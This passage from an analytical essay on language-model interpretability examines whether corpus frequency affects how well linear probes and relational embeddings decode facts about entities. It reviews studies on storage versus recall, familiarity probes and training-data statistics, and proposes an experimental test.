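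The number of possible answers could also inflate the correlation with frequency. A relation with few possible answers tends to have ones such as "English" or "Australia", which occur often on their own and together with many subjects. Its LRE may do well because it is easy to choose among a few answers, not because the model has seen each fact many times. Merullo and colleagues left out the landmark relation for a related reason, but their correlations don't control for the number of possible answers.

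Both scores use only the first token of an answer, which may carry little information. When asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo 3 7B answered "University" for 54 of them. An LRE can reproduce that answer without any information about the person. Among the mothers in the data, 61% have a name that starts with the same token as another mother's name.

A mistake of this kind nearly hid the main result of Rohweder and colleagues. The model's tokeniser splits a year such as 1743 so that the first token is a bare space. Both the model and the LRE therefore began every answer about a president's birth or election year with a space, which gave a faithfulness of 100%. After correction, the scores were 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. With the uncorrected scores for these two relations out of 28, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

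Names can also point the model to the wrong subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens ranked a fragment of "whistleblower" first, apparently because the model associates the surname with a Norwegian law firm. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it produced "machining", since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. In such cases, a low score doesn't show that the model represents the intended fact badly, because the model may not be processing the intended subject.

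### Comparing the two sets of correlations

Rohweder and colleagues also correlated faithfulness with corpus frequency, using OLMo 3 7B's training documents. The table compares their results with those of Merullo and colleagues.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LRE score | Causality | Faithfulness |
| Models behind the correlations | OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
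| Relations | 25 | 28 |
| Co-occurrence | In the same training sequence | In the same document |
| Correlation with co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with subject frequency | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with object frequency | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The studies agree about object frequency but disagree about the other two quantities. The unit of counting probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Merullo and colleagues found that document counts and sequence counts for OLMo-7B correlated at 0.99.

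The choice of relations may matter more. Three of the relations that only Rohweder and colleagues used concern the gender, religion or birthplace that the model associates with a first name. Texts don't usually state that a name is Christian or Japanese, so co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often the association appears in the pretraining data. All three relations have at most eight possible answers, and two have a faithfulness of 97%. Relations like these weaken the correlation with co-occurrence, even if it is strong for ordinary facts.

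The scores also measure different things, and causality can be high when faithfulness is not. Merullo and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, while Rohweder and colleagues used Spearman's, which compares only ranks. If the figure of 0.82 includes the early checkpoints, where many counts were still low, the wider range of frequencies would also have raised it.

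Chance could account for part of the gap. With only 28 relations, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.46 and roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.74. The OLMo 3 7B data therefore don't firmly establish that salience predicts faithfulness better than co-occurrence does. GPT-J is the only model in both studies, but Rohweder and colleagues reported frequency correlations only for OLMo 3 7B, so no model has all the figures needed for a direct comparison.

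### Whether frequency acts through salience

The salience and frequency explanations could both be right, with frequency acting through salience. If a model is trained on text where "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appear together thousands of times, it learns to associate the two, and that association may make the LRE work.

If co-occurrence affected faithfulness only through salience, as this version implies, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness (0.46) would equal the correlation between co-occurrence and salience times the correlation between salience and faithfulness (0.74). The correlation between co-occurrence and salience would then have to be about 0.62, but neither study reports it. Rohweder and colleagues checked that the lens still predicts faithfulness when they control for the number of subjects per answer and the probability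 the model assigns to each answer in neutral text. They don't report the same check for their corpus counts.

The two explanations differ most clearly when a fact is frequent but not salient, or the reverse. Suppose the training data mention a politician a million times and name his mother in 2,000 of those cases. The pair is frequent, but the mother is a minor part of what the model associates with him. Suppose the data also mention a trumpeter only 50 times, always with the word "trumpet". That pair is rare, but "trumpet" may be almost all the model associates with her name. A linear readout should work better for the politician's mother if the number of co-occurrences is what matters, and better for the trumpeter's instrument if salience is.

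A simple corpus measure of salience is the share of documents about a subject that also mention the object. This share is 0.2% for the politician's mother and 100% for the trumpeter's instrument. If salience reflected only this share, the share should predict faithfulness better than raw co-occurrence does. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that the share correlated with faithfulness at 0.45 when they averaged it over facts, about the same as raw co-occurrence. The correlation was 0.55 when they divided total joint mentions by total subject mentions. Both figures are lower than the lens's correlation of 0.74, so either salience depends on more than these counts or the counts measure exposure too crudely.

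Evidence also suggests that linear structure isn't just another measure of frequency. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied 70 relations in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It found that the more linearly readable a relation was before further training, the better the model generalised a new relation built on it. This remained true after controlling for recall, relation size and subject frequency together. But subject frequency was the weakest predictor of faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B, so controlling for it doesn't rule out an effect of co-occurrence.

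### From relation averages to single facts

The argument for a frequency effect is about single facts, such as whether a model's representation of Vaduz as the capital of Liechtenstein is harder to decode than that of Paris as the capital of France. The correlations of 0.82 and 0.74 don't establish an effect at that level because they compare whole relations.

A relation's average co-occurrence count can hide large differences between its facts. If one fact in a relation co-occurs 40,000 times and the other 19 co-occur ten times each, the average is about 2,000, which is above the threshold for OLMo-7B even though most of the facts are very rare. An LRE uses the same W and b for every subject in a relation, so a rare fact may decode well because the model handles it the same way as the frequent ones. All the facts in a relation may also decode badly, however often each occurs, because the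 relation has hundreds of possible answers.

The available results for single facts are much weaker than the averages. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared how highly the entity lens and the LRE ranked the model's answer. The correlation ranged from −0.40 for universities to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. They attribute the low values partly to shared first tokens and ambiguous names, which affect some subjects in a relation more than others.

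A strong correlation between averages can coexist with very poor predictions for single cases. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracked when a multilingual model first translated individual words correctly during pretraining. The frequency of the word, the frequency of its translation and their co-occurrence together explained only 8.7% of the variation in timing. A correlation of 0.82 between relation averages corresponds to 67% of the variation in those averages. The comparison is imperfect because the paper studied translation rather than factual recall, and measured correct answers rather than linear representations.

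Counting errors make the relationship look weaker for single facts. Both LRE studies search for exact names, so they can miss a sentence that calls Miles Davis "the bandleader" and count text in which his name and "trumpet" appear in unrelated passages. Random errors of this kind partly cancel in an average over hundreds of pairs, but not for a single pair. *LMEnt* (2025), a collection of tools for tracing facts from training data to models, instead records which entity each mention refers to, so it estimates more accurately how often a fact occurs.

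The experiment with 22 countries comes closest to a comparison within one relation. Nine of the countries came from the original data set, and the LRE predicted seven of their capitals correctly. Rohweder and colleagues added the other 13, which they describe as rarer in text, and the LRE predicted only five of their capitals correctly. It predicted "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, for example, although the model itself predicted all 22 capitals correctly. A frequency effect would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few countries it could be due to chance.

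## Rare entities: what is stored, what a probe can read and what the model recalls

In the experiment with 22 countries, the model named every capital correctly but the LRE missed ten, so the model had facts that this linear readout couldn't produce. Corpus frequency could affect whether a model stores a fact, whether a probe can read it, or whether the model states it when asked. Premise 5 treats these possible effects as one.

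### Three properties that can come apart

A model stores a fact if its weights contain enough information to produce the fact on some suitable input, such as the passage where the fact originally appeared. The fact is linearly decodable from the entity's name if a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state at the name's last token. The probe must be trained on other entities so that it can't have memorised the answer. The model recalls the fact if it produces the fact in answer to an ordinary question.

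| Stored | Decodable from the name | Recalled | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues with frozen random subject embeddings, which answered every question although linear maps found nothing in the embeddings |
| Yes | Yes | No | A hypothetical model that learned in later training to decline all questions about people, but still processes their names as before |
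| Yes | No | No | A biography that a model can continue from its opening sentences, but can't answer questions about |
| No | Yes | Possibly | A person with a typically Polish name who never appeared in the training data, and whose nationality both a probe and the model can guess from the spelling |

Guesses from spelling matter most for rare entities, because the model has little other information about them. A nationality probe may do well on obscure Polish writers even if the model has stored nothing about them. Testing the same probe on invented Polish names would show how much of its accuracy comes from spelling.

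### Storage and recall of unpopular facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately in 13 language models. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the band Love and Money. To test storage, they gave a model the original text, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue. In a second version, they followed the same text with a direct question about the bassist. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two asked for the bassist in different wordings, and two gave his name and asked for the band.

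Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage tests, and as recalled only if it passed all four questions.

The commercial models' training data was unavailable, so the study used page views as a proxy for frequency. Google's Gemini-3-Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. When answering without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed ones.

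The model both stored and recalled 60% of the unpopular facts and 84% of the popular ones, figures obtained by multiplying the two rates. If the model had stored unpopular facts as often as popular ones, the gap of 24 percentage points would have been only about three points smaller. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern in all the leading commercial models they tested.

Smaller models store much less. The table gives results for all facts together, again without reasoning. The four Gemma3 models are open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

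| Model | Facts stored | Facts stored and recalled | Share of stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |

In the three smallest Gemma3 models, popularity affected storage so much that the recall gap was no longer clearly larger than the storage gap. Frequency therefore does affect storage, but the effect is small in very capable models, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

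The last column of the table suggests that the larger Gemma3 model is better at recalling the facts it stores. The share of stored facts recalled rises from 6% in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues instead conclude from the Gemma3 models that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. Facts that are stored but can't be recalled do make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model, but that is because it stores over five times as many facts as the 1B model.

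The scoring rules also exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, which narrows the gap between popular and unpopular facts, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four questions, which widens the gap. If the tests and questions were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's storage scores would mean passing a single test 93% of the time for popular facts and 77% for unpopular ones. Its recall scores would mean passing a single question 96% and 89% of the time, so the gap would be larger for storage than for recall. This calculation is an extreme case, because the tests and questions concern the same fact and share much of their wording, so they are surely not independent. Calderon and colleagues showed that their main conclusions hold for other pass marks, but changing the pass mark does not change the rule that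 storage requires passing either test and recall requires passing all four questions.

Letting the models reason before they answer gives better evidence that they had stored the unpopular facts. Reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for unpopular facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In models trained to reason this way, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions don't require combining several facts, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

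The study didn't examine activations, so it leaves open whether a linear probe could decode an unrecalled fact from the hidden state at the entity's name. That state may already contain the attribute, but later layers may fail to select it in response to the question. Or the attribute may become available only after the model has processed more of the original passage, which had a median length of 100 words. A probe at the name would succeed only in the first case, although the model's answers would be the same in both.

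### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained probes on names to predict how many questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, before it generated any text. They asked about five questions per entity for 3,472 entities and recorded the share answered correctly for each. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 8 of 12 questions (67%) about George Washington correctly.

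The KEEN probe takes the activations at the last token of the entity's name and averages them over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. It converts a weighted sum of these averages to a score between 0 and 1. On entities left out of the training set, this score correlated with the share of questions the model answered correctly at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Views of the entity's Wikipedia page correlated with that share at only 0.25 to 0.32.

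Page views are thus a poor guide to what a model knows about a single entity. However, Gottesman and Geva calculated Pearson's correlation using raw page-view counts. A few entities have vastly more views than the rest, so using logarithms or ranks might have produced a stronger correlation.

When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, those entities' KEEN scores rose, while the scores of others tended to fall. Training on text about an entity therefore changes the linear structure at its name. However, a score of 0.67 suggests only that the model will answer about two thirds of the questions correctly. It does not show which ones or what the answers are.

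### Familiarity without reliable facts

A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The model had to describe each person or place in one sentence.

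Brzezinka trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. The probes separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, and from obscure real ones equally well, so they weren't just detecting odd features of the invented names. Brzezinka also collected five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The table shows how many of the 42 athletes the model described correctly all five times.

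| Bielik version | Probe AUC, famous against invented athletes | Always correct, strict grading | Always correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Some answers failed the strict grading only because they reached the length limit, so the lenient figures may be a better guide. On either measure, the smallest model recognised famous athletes about as well as the largest, but its answers about them were much less reliable. It often identified the person correctly and then added something false, such as that the footballer Robert Lewandowski had won a world championship.

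Brzezinka then tried to use probes to separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Where both groups had at least eight members, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The highest value came from the 11B model, with nine athletes in one group and 33 in the other.

Each of these scores comes from the best of many layers, and the best layer can score well by chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in the easier task, which had 84 athletes, the best layer still exceeded an AUC of 0.72 to 0.74 in about one run out of 20. Chance would produce even higher values with only 42 athletes. The result from the 11B model therefore suggests but doesn't establish that its activations contain some information about whether the answer will be correct.

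### Why reading familiarity is not reading the attribute

Robert Lewandowski is a footballer, and Adam Małysz is a ski jumper. A familiarity probe gives both a high score, so the score can't show which one plays football. A more accurate probe wouldn't help, because it would still reduce each name to a single number that measures familiarity.

Suppose the activations at a name are the sum of a familiarity vector and a vector for the person's sport. A probe that is perpendicular to every sport vector but not to the familiarity vector reads familiarity without interference and gives no information about the sport. A separate probe for "footballer" might succeed or fail on the same activations.

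The probes in the Bielik study appear to have used this general kind of signal. When Brzezinka trained a probe on one category and tested it on another, the average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. A probe that recognised famous athletes by their sport could not have worked on cities. The largest drops occurred for cities, whose question was worded differently, and transfer to cities became almost perfect once the wording matched.

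A model can also become familiar with a name without learning the attribute being probed. If a player's name appears thousands of times in lists of goalscorers that don't give his birthplace, the model will probably recognise the name, but a birthplace probe would fail on it. Conversely, a nationality probe might classify an invented Polish name as Polish with great confidence, even though the name is unfamiliar to the model.

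### Familiarity at ten levels of popularity

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a finer scale of popularity than famous versus obscure names. Its new data set had 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. For each of 12 models, Brzezinka trained a linear probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then used it to score all the real entities.

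The scores had a rank correlation with page views of 0.57 in Bielik-11B, but 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B, two multilingual models without a focus on Polish. The amount of Polish text in training seems to matter. The PLLuM models were made by training existing models further on Polish text, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for the one based on Mistral-NeMo-12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the one based on Llama-3.1-8B. The additional training changed much more than the frequency of these entities, but the result fits the idea that familiarity reflects exposure.

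Accuracy also rose with popularity. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular group and 68% for the most popular one. Qwen3-14B was correct only 16% of the time even for the most popular group. In both models, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and category.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a probe separately at each level of frequency. But the model probably is less familiar with obscure writers, so the probe's low familiarity scores for them may be accurate. Premise 5 instead claims that a probe for an attribute such as nationality or occupation makes more errors when the entity is rare. Testing this requires an attribute whose true value doesn't depend on popularity.

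### Changing how often entities occur

Popular entities differ from unpopular ones in more than frequency, so correlations with page views can't isolate the effect of frequency. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the frequencies directly. They trained language models with 163 million parameters from scratch and tested whether the models could compare two entities, for example by naming the larger of France and Brazil. A model that chooses the more frequent name will get this example wrong, because Brazil has about 15 times the area but France occurs about three times as often in the text used to train OLMo-2, a family of open models.

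Models of this size didn't learn the comparisons from ordinary text alone, so Chan and colleagues mixed in synthetic sentences that stated which of two countries was larger. When these made up 0.1% of the training text, the models first tended to choose the more frequent country, then the country in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one. With 0.01% or no synthetic text, they never learned the correct comparison, and with 1% they skipped the second of these three phases.

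Chan and colleagues then varied how evenly mentions were spread across countries, separately for the natural text and the synthetic sentences. In the most uneven mixture, the most frequent country occurred about 6,800 times as often as the rarest, compared with 11 times in the most even one. Spreading mentions evenly in the natural text greatly weakened the early preference for frequent countries. The models learned soonest to compare areas, and relied on area most, when both kinds of text were even, and they relied on it least when both were uneven. Late in training on uneven text, accuracy was still higher when the correct answer was the more frequent country.

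The experiment shows that the distribution of entity frequencies affects a model's answers. It doesn't show whether a probe could read a rare country's area, because it measured only those answers. Chan and colleagues' regression predicted the model's choice from the countries' frequencies, areas and positions in the question, and didn't use the hidden states.

The causal claim has two other limits. Making the distribution even changes every country's frequency at once, which is different from making one country rarer. Chan and colleagues also had to choose different natural texts to even out the counts, and they acknowledge that this changes the topics in the text.

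If a model generally prefers to output frequent names, it could fail to recall a rare entity's attribute even when the hidden state contains it. The preference also appeared in larger models trained on natural text. At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison task. Those 15 include most of the versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the facts can't fully explain the preference.

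### Repetition and varied phrasing

A fact that occurs often usually also appears in many different sentences, but repetition and varied phrasing can have separate effects. LMEnt, the collection of tools for tracing facts from training data to models, includes 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia. The models' answers at successive stages of training showed that a fact's frequency is important but doesn't fully explain when a model learns it. This evidence also comes from the models' answers, not from a linear probe for the facts.

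In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effect of variety directly. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. In one version of the data, each person had a single biography, which the model read many times. In other versions, each person had several biographies that differed in wording or sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

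When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the texts but answered hardly any questions correctly about people in the test half. With enough variety in the biographies, they answered most of the questions correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes to predict a person's attributes from the hidden state at the end of the name. The probes were nearly linear, consisting of a linear classifier on the hidden state and a small adjustment to the model's input layer. They succeeded when the model had been trained on varied biographies, but largely failed when it had been trained on only one per person. Of the experiments on frequency and phrasing described here, this one gives the most direct evidence on premise 5, because it measured both the models' answers and how well probes could decode attributes from a name.

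Suppose a biography always gives a woman's birthday, then her university, then her employer. The model can predict the employer from the preceding details without connecting it to her name, so it can complete the familiar text even if the hidden state at her name contains nothing about her employer. If the sentences appear in different orders, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has only her name to predict it from. Training then rewards the model for encoding the employer in the hidden state at her name, where a probe can read it and the model can use it to answer questions.

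Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography when other people in the training data had varied biographies. The model apparently learns to attach attributes to names from the second group and then does the same for the first. How well a probe can decode a rare entity's attributes may therefore depend less on how often that entity appears than on how the training data describe other entities of the same kind.

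These results may explain why models can't recall some of the facts they store. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues supplies the original passage, which a model needs if it has memorised a fact only in that context. An unpopular fact probably appears in fewer independent texts than a popular one, and many of its occurrences may be copies of the same Wikipedia article. A model might then pass the storage test for that fact and fail the recall test. Calderon and colleagues counted page views but didn't count distinct phrasings, so their data can't confirm this.

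Varied phrasing may also contribute to the frequency thresholds for good LREs. Merullo and colleagues counted how often a subject and object occurred together, without separating repeated sentences from new ones. A relation whose pairs co-occur thousands of times probably also appears in many different phrasings, so either the frequency or the variety could make the relation linear.

### How well the evidence supports premise 5

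The evidence for premise 5 is strongest for recall. Models answer questions about popular entities more accurately, and changing how often entities appear in training changes the models' answers. Storage also depends on popularity in small models, but the gap between popular and rare entities shrinks to a few percentage points in the strongest models tested. The evidence is much weaker for the linear decoding of attributes, which the argument depends on. LREs work better for relations whose pairs often occur together, and varied phrasing makes attributes decodable from a name. However, none of the studies described here reports attribute probe accuracy by entity frequency.

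Even if rare entities do decode worse, the cause may differ from the one that applies to rarely active features. According to the firing-rate argument, training gives a rare feature a short or crowded representation vector, which affects every input where the feature is active. But "footballer" is a common feature, and obscure players share its vector with famous ones. If the model has rarely seen a player's name, the problem may be the feature's value at that name. Lengthening the "footballer" vector would not be the natural remedy, since it already works well for other players.

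In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, suppose that "footballer" has a value of 1 at famous players' names and 0.5 at obscure ones. A probe trained on famous players has its threshold at 0.5, so it misses half of the obscure players. Its AUC for separating obscure players from people who don't play football is still 0.988. Someone who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that the model represents obscure players very badly, but a lower threshold would detect nearly all of them.

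A direct test would use an open model whose training data are available and a single attribute, such as a person's sport. The experimenters would group people by how often their names appear with that sport in the training data, then test one probe on each group, with samples matched in size and positive rate. Reporting both AUC and accuracy for each group would distinguish a badly placed threshold from a missing signal. Testing the probe on invented names would show how much it relies on spelling. Recording whether the model stores and recalls each fact would show which kind of failure a low probe score reflects.

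The experimenters would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. With 42 per group, as in the first Bielik study, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 percentage points or more.
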